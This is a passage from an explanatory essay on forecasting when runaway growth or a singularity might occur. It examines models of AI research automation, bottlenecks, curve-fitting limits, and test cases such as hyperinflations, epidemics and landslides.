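so two forecasters who agree on r can disagree about B. With r at 1.39, a λ of 1.40 gives the 17-month wait, but a λ of 1 gives 23 months and a λ of 0.5 gives 47. The high value needs some defence. It means that doubling the research effort makes progress 2.6 times as fast, whereas one would expect less than a doubling if researchers sometimes duplicate each other's work.

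Chan and colleagues draw on estimates for three subfields of AI. Dong reports that the central values of r lie between about 1.2 and 1.9. If λ stays at 1.40, these values give waits of 28 and 10 months. The spread would be wider if it included the error in each estimate.

In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) finds it about as likely as not that r is high enough. His model separates gains in capability, which let AI perform a larger share of research tasks, from gains in efficiency, which let it do more work per unit of computation on tasks it can already perform. With a fixed stock of chips and a fixed number of people, a self-sustaining acceleration requires both kinds of progress to be fast enough, and extra progress of one kind cannot make up for too little of the other. If AI stops taking on new tasks, the tasks left to people limit the pace of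 research. If AI takes on more tasks without becoming more efficient, the same chips have to do more work.

Tadepalli calibrated both rates with recent data and ran the model many times with different plausible values. An explosion occurred in 49 per cent of the runs. Because that is less than half, these results give no median date for an explosion. Capability was probably improving fast enough for one, but efficiency was borderline. Uncertainty about efficiency's rate of improvement accounted for 45 per cent of the uncertainty in the outcome, so better measurements of efficiency would be the most useful data for a forecaster to collect.

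### Feedback through chips and money

AI can speed up AI research by improving software, by helping to design better chips, and by generating income that pays for more research. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, a working paper from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model an economy with several research sectors. They find two kinds of feedback. Technology in one sector makes research in the others more productive, and higher output finances more research in every sector. Growth becomes explosive if the combined feedback is stronger than the tendency of ideas to get harder to find.

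A simplified case shows why several weak feedback loops can combine into a strong one. Let f be the share of research tasks that AI performs, and suppose that plentiful work on some tasks can partly make up for scarce work on others. Software alone then produces runaway growth if r·f > 1. With r at 1.39, AI would have to perform 72 per cent of the tasks. The threshold would be 83 per cent if r were 1.2 and 53 per cent if it were 1.9.

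Now add research on chips. A faster chip and a more efficient program both increase the number of AI researchers that a company can run, so progress in either sector helps both. The condition becomes

r_software·f_software + r_chips·f_chips > 1

Suppose that r for software is 0.9. The software loop alone would then slow down, even with full automation. If r for chips were 3, automating 5 per cent of chip research would add 0.15 and bring the total to 1.05, above the threshold of 1. These values of r are only illustrative, but they show how a little automation outside software could prevent the slowdown.

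Davidson, Halperin and colleagues report such a case in a simulation calibrated to trends in AI progress. When they automated all software research and 5 per cent of research in other sectors, the simulated economy reached a singularity within six years. In the single-equation model, with a doubling time of 4.5 months, a six-year wait corresponds to a B of about 0.09 instead of 0.39. The models are not directly comparable, because the single-equation model describes software and the simulation describes a whole economy. Still, both use recent AI progress, and their dates would differ by more than four years even if full automation arrived on the same day.

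Modeling several sectors also makes the forecast harder to test, because the forecaster needs returns and automation shares for every sector, along with the strength of each link between sectors. Forecasting a software explosion requires returns and automation shares for only one industry. The wider model does, however, include ways to expand the supply of computation, which the simple equation holds fixed.

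### Whether bottlenecks would stop the loop

Most critics of these models accept that AI could do a great deal of research, but doubt that research can keep speeding up if some of the things it needs do not. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones treat AI as the latest stage in at least 200 years of automation, from the spinning jenny to the computer chip. Growth rates were roughly constant over most of the twentieth century, so automating more tasks does not necessarily make growth accelerate.

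Tasks that machines cannot do may be the reason. The 72 per cent threshold rests on the assumption that more work on some tasks can make up for less work on others. If every task is essential, the slowest one limits the speed of the whole. If AI did 90 per cent of research work instantly and people did the remaining 10 per cent at their old speed, research would become ten times as fast, and further improvements in AI would not make it any faster. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues reply that bottlenecks do not overturn their result if automation advances quickly enough. When the human share falls from 10 per cent to 1 per cent, the maximum speed-up rises from 10 times to 100 times. Growth can therefore keep accelerating as long as the human share keeps shrinking, but it stops accelerating if people must still do even one essential task.

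Computation for experiments may be a tighter constraint. AI researchers test their ideas by training models, and a thousand times as many researchers sharing the same chips would have a thousandth of the computation each. In the past, AI companies bought more chips as they hired more people. An estimate of r based on attributing all the progress to the added researchers is therefore too high for a period in which only the number of researchers grows. Reducing r by 28 per cent would bring Chan and colleagues' estimate of 1.39 down to the threshold of 1, and halving it would put all three of their subfields below the threshold.

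Eth and Davidson answer that algorithmic progress has historically made experiments, as well as training runs, more efficient. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments of a given kind, so the number of experiments researchers can run grows with A even without new hardware. AI has begun to contribute to these gains. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gives the example of AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system whose discoveries reduced the training time of a language model by 1 per cent.

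This answer depends on how large the experiments have to be. Reducing the computation each experiment needs removes much of the constraint if researchers can trust results from small models. But if ideas that work on small models often fail on large ones, researchers need tests close to the size of the largest training runs. With a fixed stock of chips, the number of those tests stays the same as efficiency improves, because developers tend to use the gains to train a better model with the same computation.

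Past data cannot easily separate the two possibilities, because researchers and chips increased together. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, call for experiments instead. One could, for example, give similar teams different amounts of computation and compare their progress. A commenter on their article doubts that this is feasible and would rather study the obstacles to automating AI research. Current systems may need far more examples than people do, or may fail to learn continually from experience. A forecast needs to consider both such obstacles, which would affect when the loop starts, and the argument about computation, which concerns what happens afterwards.

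The number of researchers who can usefully work at once is also limited. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that extra researchers speed up progress only if they can divide the work into useful parts, do them at the same time and combine the results. Standard models assume that each doubling of the workforce raises the speed of research by the same proportion, however large the workforce already is. On Chan and colleagues' numbers, if automation increased the research workforce a thousandfold and λ stayed at 1.40, progress would become 16,000 times as fast, and software that doubles in 4.5 months would double every 12 minutes. The 17-month calculation avoids this result because it starts at the present pace and leaves out the jump in the workforce.

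If adding researchers becomes less useful as their number grows, λ falls, and runaway growth ends when λ drops below β. Better AI can partly avoid this problem, since making researchers faster or more skilled does not require dividing the work more finely. Epoch AI still considers a technological explosion probable after automation, but finds the usual empirical case for it weaker. That seems fair, because the usual estimates of λ and r come from a workforce of thousands of people, and the forecast applies them to a workforce of millions.

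Training, testing and deploying a model all take time, which the feedback equation leaves out. If these steps have a minimum duration, Ord's result on generation times rules out a singularity, and Li and colleagues prove the same for versions of this model with a fixed deployment delay. Eth and Davidson's point about more efficient training also eases this constraint, since better algorithms might cut a three-month training run to one month. Progress could still become extremely fast even with a minimum duration, so this argument weakens the case for a critical time much more than it weakens a forecast of a year's progress every five weeks.

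Genewein and colleagues expect frictions to turn hyperbolic growth into an S-curve well before the singularity. They add that AI has only just begun to automate AI research, so nobody yet knows at what point growth would stop being hyperbolic. Frictions might limit the acceleration to a factor of two or allow a factor of a thousand, and a hyperbolic model would give the same wrong critical time in either case.

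### A limit from power and a slope to measure

Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025), in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, look for conditions under which an AI developer could rule out runaway growth. They write I for capability and show that if it always grows at least as fast as a·I^p, with p above 1, it becomes infinite within a time of

I₀^(1−p) / (a·(p − 1))

where I₀ is the present capability. With p equal to 1 + B, this is the formula for the critical time in another notation. It gives an upper bound here because they assume only a minimum speed of growth, and any extra speed brings the date forward. If p is 1 or less and a stays bounded, a curve that grows no faster than a·I^p never becomes infinite.

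Jafari and colleagues also derive limits from power supply, cooling and the speed at which data can move through a computer. A data centre with a fixed supply of electricity can perform only a limited number of operations per second, because erasing a bit takes at least the energy set by Landauer's limit. If every further unit of capability requires at least some minimum number of operations, capability can grow at most linearly, so it stays finite on every date. They therefore propose power caps as a safety measure.

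The condition about a minimum number of operations is important because algorithmic progress reduces the operations needed for a given result. Physical limits guarantee that useful work requires some operations, but they do not determine how many a unit of capability requires. A power cap can also allow a lot of computation. With chips that perform 10^13 operations per joule, a data centre drawing 100 megawatts performs 10^21 operations per second, as many as a million human brains on the common estimate of 10^15 each. A cap at that level would prevent infinite capability but could still allow a dangerous amount.

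Jafari and colleagues propose that developers who want to know whether growth is on a runaway path measure p directly. They plot the logarithm of the speed of improvement against the logarithm of capability, and the slope is p. This avoids having to estimate λ and β separately, and it includes the effect of any bottleneck that is already slowing progress. Suppose that a capability score is rising by 10 points a year when it is at 100, and by 30 points a year when it reaches 200. The speed has tripled while the score has doubled, so the slope is log 3 / log 2, or 1.58. If the slope stays at that value, the score will become infinite about 11 years after it reaches 200.

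But the slope depends on where the scale begins. If the testers subtract 50 points from every score, the same two measurements become 50 and 150, with the same gains of 10 and 30 points a year. The score and the yearly gain then both triple, so the slope is exactly 1, growth is exponential and there is no critical time. The difference between the two scales would fade once the scores were far larger than 50, but most of the acceleration would have happened by then. Jafari and colleagues remove the ambiguity by convention, starting their scale from zero at a reference date, but a different reference date would give a different slope.

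## Why early data cannot fix the date

Even on an agreed scale, the slope that Jafari and colleagues propose to measure is hard to estimate early, because a curve that will become infinite starts out very much like one that stays finite. For example, the hyperbola 100/(100 − t) and the exponential e^(t/100), with t in years, both begin at 1 and at first grow by 1 per cent a year, but only the hyperbola becomes infinite, in year 100.

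| Year | Hyperbola | Exponential | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.11 | 1.11 | 1.005 |
| 30 | 1.43 | 1.35 | 1.06 |
| 50 | 2.00 | 1.65 | 1.21 |
| 70 | 3.33 | 2.01 | 1.66 |
| 90 | 10.00 | 2.46 | 4.07 |

The curves differ by half a per cent after 10 years and by 6 per cent after 30. The population estimates behind the 1960 doomsday forecast were typically about 7 per cent off its curve, and errors that large would hide the difference for the first third of the period.

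In practice the difference is even harder to see, because a forecaster does not know the true growth rate and will choose whichever exponential fits best. An exponential that starts slightly below 1 and grows at 1.19 per cent a year stays within 0.8 per cent of the hyperbola for the first 30 years. Over the first 50 years, the best exponential stays within 3 per cent.

On a graph of the logarithm against time, an exponential is a straight line and a hyperbola bends upwards, so the bend is the only evidence for a critical time. Suppose a forecaster takes one measurement a year for 30 years, each with an independent error of about 5 per cent. The standard error of the estimated bend is nearly twice the true bend. In almost three cases out of ten, measurement error would make the fitted curve bend downwards, and the forecaster would find no critical time.

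### Identifiability

A parameter is identifiable if observations can determine its value. In *Parameter uncertainty in dynamical models*, Karami, Smirnova and colleagues (2026) distinguish two kinds of identifiability. A parameter is structurally identifiable if perfect, noise-free data would determine a single value for it. Its practical identifiability depends on how precisely researchers can estimate it from limited, noisy data. The hyperbola's critical time is structurally identifiable because a few exact measurements would determine it, but it is practically unidentifiable from 30 years of ordinary data.

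In *Classification of Possible Finite-Time Singularities by Functional Renormalization*, Gluzman and Sornette estimate when a curve becomes infinite using only two exact numbers, which describe how it begins to rise and how that rise accelerates. They calculate a critical time of 1.566, within 0.3 per cent of the true value of 1.571. But their method predicts a singularity only if the acceleration is large enough compared with the initial rise. If a measurement error had made the acceleration look a quarter smaller, the method would have predicted a smooth peak.

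### S-curves and their ceilings

Forecasters who expect growth to level off have a similar problem. Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, explain that early data on an S-curve reveal its growth rate but very little about its ceiling or inflection point. They write the speed of growth as

dy/dt = k·H(y)·y

where k is the initial growth rate and H is a damping factor, which starts at 1 and falls to 0 at the ceiling. Before the damping takes effect, the curve is an exponential, whatever its ceiling.

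In a logistic curve with ceiling L, H is 1 − y/L, so the damping begins at once and exact measurements would reveal L. But the damping is tiny at first. When the quantity is at 1 per cent of its ceiling, a growth rate that started at 5 per cent has fallen only to 4.95 per cent.

If damping begins later, even exact early measurements cannot fix the date. In one example from Sandberg and colleagues, H stays at exactly 1 until the quantity reaches half its ceiling, then falls steadily to 0. They draw the resulting growth curve for ceilings of 0.5, 1, 2 and 5. All four curves are identical until the quantity reaches 0.25, so even infinitely many noise-free measurements before that point could not distinguish them. The lowest curve has its inflection point at 0.25 and the highest at 2.5, which is 3.3 doublings later. If the quantity doubles every two years, a forecaster with only those measurements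 could not choose between two inflection dates more than six years apart.

A forecaster can avoid this problem by assuming that the curve is logistic, because the fit then always produces a ceiling. But the ceiling comes from the assumption, and Sandberg and colleagues call the result "spurious certainty". Real growth often has damping that early data cannot show. The first people to adopt a technology may behave differently from the majority who follow. One simulated epidemic had two such groups, containing 10 and 90 per cent of the population. Two very different sets of assumptions about immunity and incubation produced the same case numbers for 18 days, after which the numbers diverged strongly.

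Biologists have found the same problem in their growth models. *Geometric analysis enables biological insight from complex non-identifiable models using simple surrogates* (2022) reports that measurements from the first five days of a tumour's growth determine its growth rate but not its maximum size. In *Parameter estimation and uncertainty quantification using information geometry* (2021), data from the early and middle parts of a logistic curve were consistent with an extremely wide range of maximum values.

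The formula for ceiling dates avoids the difficulty by taking the ceiling from physics and only the growth rate from data. There could still be a lower ceiling that nobody has thought of, and the growth record would not reveal it in advance.

### Peaks that stay close to the present

Early S-curve fits also tend to place the inflection point too early. Sandberg and colleagues simulated an epidemic and fitted a new logistic curve as each batch of cases arrived. Until the true inflection point at around day 20, the estimated one stayed close to the date of each forecast. Early estimates of the ceiling tended towards twice the current level, because a logistic curve reaches its inflection point at half its ceiling. Each early forecast therefore implied that growth was about to slow.

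Modis (2007), who had fitted 15,000 to 20,000 logistic curves, describes the same bias in *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves*. He reports that every fitting program tends to produce ceilings that are too low, and that noise makes this worse. He compensates by fitting the data several times with different weights and keeping the highest ceiling. Even so, his forecast of the number of American Nobel laureates was 18 per cent too low ten years later, which he says was within the error he should have expected.

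Modis and Alain Debecker had measured such errors on some 35,000 simulated curves. According to *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits*, the error in the ceiling is less than 20 per cent, with 90 per cent confidence, if the data cover at least half the curve and each point is accurate to within 10 per cent. This result is useful for predicting a ceiling but not an inflection point, because data covering half the curve already reach the inflection point.

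Forecasts of "peak oil", the date when world oil production starts to decline, show the bias over several decades. In 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert predicted that world production would peak between 1985 and 2000. Sandberg and colleagues collected later predictions and found that forecasters repeatedly expected an imminent peak while production kept rising. These forecasters had plenty of data and good reason to expect a peak, since oil is finite. Some did not fit S-curves, so the bias of that method cannot explain every failure.

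A slowdown in growth is also weaker evidence of a coming peak than it seems. Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020), in *Predictability*, modelled the first wave of Covid-19 in Spain with data up to 29 March 2020. Growth in cases was slowing by then, but their model produced the same slowdown whether the epidemic was approaching a peak or settling into slower exponential growth. They put the probability of a peak under the existing restrictions at 26 per cent. Cases did peak around 18 April, but the government had tightened the restrictions on 30 March, so the peak does not show that the estimate was wrong. Even with complete, error-free artificial data, the model still gave a very wide range of possible futures.

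### Hyperinflation as a test

Nobody can check an estimated critical time for the world economy until the date arrives, but estimates for past hyperinflations can be checked now. The mechanism of hyperinflation also resembles the one behind a technological singularity. When prices rise, people expect further rises and raise their own prices, which speeds up inflation further. In *Finite-Time Singularity Signature of Hyperinflation*, Sornette, Takayasu and Zhou applied the growth equation to the inflation rate and fitted the resulting curve to seven episodes.

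| Country | Data | Critical time |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | January 1920 to November 1923 | 18 December 1923 |
| Hungary | April 1945 to July 1946 | 3 September 1946 |
| Peru | 1969 to 1990 | April 1991 |
| Bolivia | 1969 to 1985 | December 1986 |
| Israel | 1969 to 1985 | between 2020 and 2080 |
| Brazil | 1969 to 1994 | between 2020 and 2080 |
| Nicaragua | 1969 to 1991 | between 2020 and 2080 |

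The first four dates are sensible. Hungary, for example, replaced its currency in the summer of 1946, a few weeks before the critical time. But the data for these fits covered 89 to 97 per cent of the time from the start of each series to its critical time. In the opening example, that corresponds to year 89 or later, when the hyperbola is about four times as high as the exponential. These results show that a late fit can work, but only the German and Hungarian dates stayed the same when the three researchers used just the second half of each series. Peru's date moved by a few months and Bolivia's by a few years.

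They suggested that the other three fits had failed because prices were already starting to level off when the data ended. Szybisz and Szybisz (2016), in *Hyperinflation in Brazil, Israel, and Nicaragua revisited*, found a different cause in each country.

Brazil's government introduced a stabilisation plan in 1990, and no single curve could describe prices both before and after it. Data up to 1990 gave a critical time of 1999, plus or minus six years. The International Monetary Fund later corrected Nicaragua's inflation figures, which moved the peak from 1988 to 1987. The corrected data up to 1987 gave a critical time in September of that year, but including 1988 moved it to 1992. When Modis updated his curve for AIDS victims in the United States after ten years, he was also surprised to find that some of the old figures had changed by up to 80 per cent.

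Israel's case matters most for singularity forecasts, because its figures contained neither an abrupt break nor a known error and still gave no usable date. A fitting program adjusts the parameters in small steps and stops when further steps barely improve the fit. A standard stopping rule put the critical time at 2061, plus or minus 72 years, while a stricter rule moved it to 2527, plus or minus 456 years, with only a slightly better fit. The program was reducing the growth exponent towards zero, which makes the wait, given by 1/(B·g), grow without limit. A curve with no critical time fitted the prices just as well. Leaving out 1985, when Israel stabilised its prices, made little difference, so levelling off does not explain the failure. Inflation had accelerated for over a decade without following a curve that becomes infinite, which Szybisz and Szybisz attribute to constant but incomplete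 efforts to stop it.

The formula also explains why errors in the date are lopsided. Overestimating B by 50 per cent makes the estimated wait a third too short, but underestimating B by 50 per cent doubles it. In *Finite-time singularity in the evolution of hyperinflation episodes*, Szybisz and Szybisz (2008) saw this effect when they added random errors to Peru's inflation figures. The uncertainty in the critical time rose steadily for errors of up to about 30 per cent. Beyond that it rose steeply, and the estimates spread towards later dates.

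The same paper contains a forecast made while prices were still rising. It used data for Zimbabwe up to 2007 and put the critical time at mid-2009, plus or minus nine months. Zimbabwe abandoned its currency in early 2009, within that range. This is better evidence than a fit to a finished episode, but the data again covered more than nine-tenths of the interval, and Zimbabwe was already known to be in hyperinflation.

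Even a late fit can leave more than one plausible date. *Modified Profile Likelihood Inference and Interval Forecast* (2016) examines a similar model of the Shanghai stock market bubble, fitted to the 180 days before the market peaked on 12 June 2015. The best-fitting critical time was 7 July, but the error for 18 June was only 1 per cent larger. In the historical bubbles in *Computational LPPL Fit to Financial Bubbles* (2010), the best-fitting critical time always came after the actual crash. Some delay is expected because growth has to break before the curve becomes infinite, but it makes the critical time a poor estimate of when the break will come.

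### The choice of data series

Early in a hyperinflation, the choice of data series can determine whether a forecaster gets a date at all. Near the end, the choice has little effect on the date. Germany's exchange rate gave a critical time of 18 December 1923, and its price index gave 5 January 1924.

Pedersen (2026) fitted hyperbolas to five data series about AI in *The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday*, a half-joking blog post with a serious method. The series were scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models; the amount of text a dollar buys from a model; the time between major releases; the share of code written by the assistant Copilot; and the number of research papers about "emergent" behaviour in the previous 12 months.

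For each series, Pedersen tried many critical times and looked for one that fitted better than the dates on either side of it. Only the count of papers had one, on a Tuesday in 2034. For the other four, the fit kept improving as the date moved further away, because a hyperbola with a very distant critical time is almost a straight line. If Pedersen had fitted all five together, the date would have been wherever the search stopped. Removing the papers also put the date wherever the search stopped, while removing any other series did not change it. Correcting three mistakes that a reader found in the MMLU scores did not move the date by even a millisecond.

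Pedersen concludes that human excitement about AI is accelerating while the machines improve at a constant rate. The first claim fairly describes the paper count, but the second does not follow. An exam score and a share of code cannot exceed 100 per cent, so neither could keep following a hyperbola, however fast AI improved. Copilot's series also had only two points, which a hyperbola of this form can fit perfectly. For the amount of text per dollar, Pedersen took the logarithm, which turns exponential growth into a straight line. The paper count was one of the few series in which a critical time could easily have appeared.

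Random errors also make some series bend upwards even when the underlying growth is steady, so a forecaster who keeps trying series until one produces a critical time will eventually find one by chance.

### Which uncertainty is largest

These examples involve noise in the measurements, structural uncertainty about which curve is right, and ambiguity about what the date refers to.

In the opening example, if the forecaster with 30 years of data knew that the growth exponent B was 1, noise would still leave a 95 per cent range for the critical time of roughly year 88 to year 118. A curve with B at 0.5 fits the same data about equally well, but its central estimate is year 185. With B at zero there is no critical time. Early on, structural uncertainty is therefore much larger than the uncertainty from noise within any one model, and noise matters mainly because it makes the right model hard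 to identify.

Karami and colleagues warn that a narrow confidence interval may contain the true value less often than it should, especially when the forecaster has chosen the wrong curve. The choice of curve is also in doubt for current AI data. *Hyperbolic trend with upcoming singularity fits METR* proposes a hyperbola instead of the usual exponential for the AI evaluator METR's measurements of how long a task AI can complete.

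No amount of data can remove ambiguity about which quantity to forecast. Better measurements might change both Pedersen's date of 2034 for research papers and Johansen and Sornette's date of 2078 for population, but the average of the two would still not correspond to any event. The forecaster has to decide which quantity matters before fitting a curve to it.

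## How repeated measurement narrows the estimate

If a forecaster knows that a quantity grows hyperbolically with a growth exponent B of 1, each new measurement of it improves the estimate of the critical time by an amount the forecaster can calculate in advance.

### A line that reaches zero

The reciprocal of the previous section's hyperbola, y = 100/(100 − t), is a straight line:

1/y = 1 − t/100

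In this example, 1/y starts at 1, falls by 0.01 a year and reaches zero at the critical time, year 100. A forecaster can therefore estimate the critical time by plotting one reading of 1/y each year, fitting a straight line and extending it to zero, much as Yakovenko did for world population. Each reading has an independent random error with standard deviation σ = 0.05.

The fitted line can have the wrong height or the wrong slope. Its height at the middle of the record has a standard error of σ/√n, like any average of n readings. Its slope has a standard error of σ/√S, where S is the sum of the squared distances, in years, between the readings and the middle of the record. A wrong slope does more damage further from the middle. At a distance of d years, it moves the line up or down by d·σ/√S. The two errors are independent, so their squares add, and if d is the distance from the middle of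 the record to t_c, the line's height at t_c has a standard error of

σ·√(1/n + d²/S)

A line that is 0.01 too high reaches zero a year late. Dividing by the yearly fall, b = 0.01, therefore turns the error in height into an error in years:

error in t_c ≈ (σ/b)·√(1/n + d²/S)

For n yearly readings, S is n(n² − 1)/12. With 30 readings, S is about 2,250, the middle of the record is year 15.5, and d is 84.5 years, so the error is 5 × √(0.03 + 3.18), or about 9 years.

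| Yearly readings | Years left | Standard error of the date, in years | Error as a share of the years left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | 52 | 58% |
| 30 | 70 | 9.0 | 13% |
| 60 | 40 | 2.7 | 7% |
| 90 | 10 | 1.2 | 12% |

The figure for ten readings is rough because the estimated slope is so uncertain. The line would reach zero in year 66 if the slope came out one standard error too steep, and in year 216 if it came out one standard error too shallow. About one time in thirty, the line would slope upwards and give no date.

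Lengthening the record reduces the error more than taking readings more often. Taking readings four times as often halves the error, provided the errors stay independent. Doubling the length of the record cuts it by more than half, because S grows with the cube of the length while d shrinks. Going from 30 years to 60, for example, cuts the error by a factor of more than three. To match that by year 30, the forecaster would have needed monthly readings from the start, 360 in total instead of 60 annual ones.

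The last column of the table gets worse at the end because an error of 0.05 is half the value of 1/y in year 90. If each reading were accurate to 5 per cent of its own value, the late readings would be the most informative. With suitable weights, the error after 90 readings would then be about three months instead of 1.2 years. So the forecaster needs to know how the errors behave, and the usual straight-line fit may rest on wrong assumptions about them. *Forecasting volcanic eruptions and other material failure phenomena* tested the fit on laboratory and volcano data and found that its assumptions did not match the errors in either.

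### Landslides and eruptions

Geologists have used this line on hillsides and volcanoes, where forecasters can check a prediction without waiting decades. Before some landslides, the speed of the slope rises in proportion to 1 divided by the time left, so 1 divided by the speed falls in a straight line towards the collapse. On 9 October 1963, a slope in the Italian Alps slid into the Vaiont reservoir, and the wave killed 2,000 people in the village downstream. The geologist Barry Voight later said that the straight line would have given the date more than ten days ahead.

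In *Towards Landslide Predictions*, Sornette, Helmstetter and colleagues cut off the Vaiont record at successive dates before the collapse and made a forecast from each. With a model of friction on the sliding surface, they predicted the date to within about a day up to 20 days ahead. Unlike anyone watching at the time, they knew that the slope had collapsed. When the best fit had no singularity, they used the best fit that did.

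*The limits of predictability of volcanic eruptions from accelerating rates of earthquakes* (2013) used simulations to test how accurate such forecasts could be if the model were exactly right. Each simulated volcano produced earthquakes at an accelerating rate for 500 days before erupting. Twenty-five days before the eruption, one forecast in ten was more than 8 days early or late when the forecaster knew the exponent of the curve. When the forecaster also had to estimate the exponent, one in ten was more than 18 days early or late. Real earthquake records departed from the model and gave larger errors, especially close to the eruption.

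The errors are also lopsided, as expected from the formula 1/(B·g). *Probabilistic enhancement of the Failure Forecast Method using a stochastic differential equation* (2018) looked back at past eruptions. With one method, the least certain forecast ranged from 89 days earlier to 384 days later, and the most certain from 3 days earlier to 6 days later. Another method gave much narrower ranges, but it tended to be correct only when the eruption was close.

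### When shocks persist

The regression example assumes that whatever disturbs one reading has no effect on the next, but in technology the effects often last. A new process that halves a product's cost has a lasting effect, as do the shocks in Roodman's model of world output. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) treats the logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk with drift. Each year's change is the average rate of improvement plus a random shock, and the shocks accumulate.

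A forecaster who uses the last m yearly changes to predict the cost τ years ahead then has a typical squared error of

K²·(τ + τ²/m)

where K is the typical size of a yearly shock. (Very short records also need a correction factor.) The first term comes from shocks that have not happened yet, so no amount of past data can reduce it. The second comes from misjudging the average rate, which matters more at long horizons and less with a long record. For a forecast 20 years ahead, the typical error is 10K with 5 past changes and 6.7K with 16. With an endless record it would still be 4.5K.

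Taking readings more often over the same period doesn't improve the estimate of the average rate. The average of the yearly changes is the last value minus the first, divided by the number of years, because the intermediate values cancel. Monthly readings would give the same rate.

Farmer and Lafond tested the formula on 53 technologies, including transistors, solar panels and Japanese beer. From each possible past date, they used only the five preceding changes to forecast up to 20 years ahead, which produced 6,391 forecasts to compare with what happened. The errors grew with the horizon as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as expected. Bad years tended to follow bad years, and the model matched the results well once it allowed for this. Errors also fell as the record lengthened from 4 changes to 16, so old data were still useful. At long horizons, progress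 was slightly slower than forecast.

The same result gives a rough margin of error for a ceiling date. Farmer and Lafond found that faster-improving technologies also have larger shocks. For a technology that doubles every two years, their relation implies that a typical shock is about 80 per cent as large as a year's progress. A forecast made in 2025 from 25 years of data has chips reaching Landauer's limit in 2068. If the energy efficiency of chips behaves like the costs Farmer and Lafond studied, that forecast has a standard error of about 12 years. By 2050, with 50 years of data and 18 years to go, the error would be five or six years, mostly because of shocks that had not yet happened.

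### Improvements that arrive at random

Chance affects runaway growth in a similar way. Li and colleagues replaced the smooth progress in the feedback equation for AI research with separate improvements. Each improvement multiplies software quality by the same factor and arrives after a random wait, which gets shorter on average as quality rises. They used Chan and colleagues' central values of 0.39 for B and one doubling per 4.5 months for the initial pace of progress. The table shows their results for improvements of different sizes.

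| Each improvement | Average time to explosion, months | 90% range, months | Typical error, as a share of the time left | Improvements needed to detect acceleration | Average months left by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 16.7 | 15.5 to 17.9 | 4% | 130 | 10.1 |
| 10% | 17.0 | 13.4 to 21.0 | 14% | 30 | 5.6 |
| Doubling | 19.0 | 9.7 to 31.9 | 37% | 9 | 1.7 |
| Tenfold | 25.2 | 6.9 to 57.0 | 65% | 5 | 0.3 |

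Unusually short and long waits mostly cancel out when progress consists of many small steps, but one long wait can delay the whole explosion if there are only a few large steps.

The error never shrinks as a share of the time left, because after each improvement the remaining process has the same proportions and only runs faster. If each improvement doubles software quality, the typical error is 7 months when 19 months are left and three weeks when 1.9 months are left. The estimated calendar date becomes more precise, but this doesn't help someone who needs a fixed amount of time to prepare. Li and colleagues consider a response that takes 12 months and must be ready in time with 95 per cent probability. It has to begin while the average doubling still takes at least 5.6 months. Their example starts when the average doubling takes 4.5 months, so even a response begun on the first day has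 only an 86 per cent chance of finishing in time.

This limit applies even to a forecaster who knows B and the current pace exactly. More data can reveal those numbers, but not the lengths of future waits.

### Telling acceleration from steady growth

Li and colleagues also asked how many improvements an observer has to see before deciding whether they are arriving at a constant rate or an accelerating one. They wanted a probability of error of at most 5 per cent in either case. Let h be the size of an improvement, so that h is 0.1 for 10 per cent. Each improvement raises the logarithm of the arrival rate by

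ℓ = B·ln(1 + h)

After k improvements the two hypotheses differ by kℓ, and the evidence in the next waiting time is proportional to the square of that difference. Over n improvements the evidence adds up to something proportional to ℓ²n³. The number needed is therefore proportional to ℓ^(−2/3), and for a 5 per cent error it is approximately

n ≈ 3.19·ℓ^(−2/3)

The formula gives 29 improvements of 10 per cent or 129 of 1 per cent, while an exact calculation gives 30 or 130. The cube of n is also why a long record was so valuable in the regression.

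Measuring small improvements gives an earlier warning than measuring doublings. After 130 improvements of 1 per cent, software is less than four times better than at the start, and about 60 per cent of the expected time is left. After nine doublings, it is 512 times better, and less than a tenth of the time is left.

A real observer would do worse, because the calculation assumes one who knows the initial rate of improvement and the size of each step, and who sees every effective improvement as it happens. People outside AI companies see only papers and new models. Li and colleagues suggest that not knowing the initial rate would raise the number needed by about 60 per cent, though they have not proved this. The calculation also assumes that the observer decides only once, and someone who repeats the test after every improvement has more chances to raise a false alarm.

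*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) used a simulation closer to what outsiders can observe, generating artificial test scores for AI models and then doubling the models' rate of progress. With moderate noise, the method detected the change within two or three months. But when the rate of progress had not changed, it reported an acceleration 38 per cent of the time on average. Noise mattered more than the size of the acceleration. Raising the noise from half the baseline level to four times that level made detection take about four times as long.

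### Why the average wait can be infinite

If B might be close to zero, the average waiting time is infinite, even if the forecaster is certain that an explosion will happen. Li and colleagues prove this for any distribution of B that gives some probability to values just above zero. The wait is 1/(B·g), so it exceeds 10 years only if B is below some small number, and exceeds 20 years only if B is below half that number. Doubling the wait therefore halves the probability of exceeding it. Waits of 10 to 20 years then add as much to the average as waits of 20 to 40 years, or 40 to 80, and so on, so the sum grows without limit.

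For example, one published 90 per cent range for r is 0.73 to 2.09, which implies a 74 per cent chance that r is above 1, the condition for a software explosion. If one occurs, the median wait is 17 months, with a 15 per cent chance of more than five years and a 7 per cent chance of more than ten. Each further doubling of the horizon adds about six months to the average wait.

Better measurement of B soon makes the problem negligible. If researchers narrowed B to 0.39 with a standard error of 0.1, a normal distribution would still put a little probability near zero, so the average would still be infinite. But each doubling of the horizon would add less than seven hours to the average calculated up to that horizon. With present uncertainty, a median date or the probability of a singularity by a given year is a more useful summary than an average date.

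### Weighing three curves against each other

A forecaster who is unsure which type of curve applies can give each candidate a probability and revise it with Bayes' rule after each new reading. The forecaster multiplies each curve's probability by its likelihood, which measures how well the curve predicted the reading, and then rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

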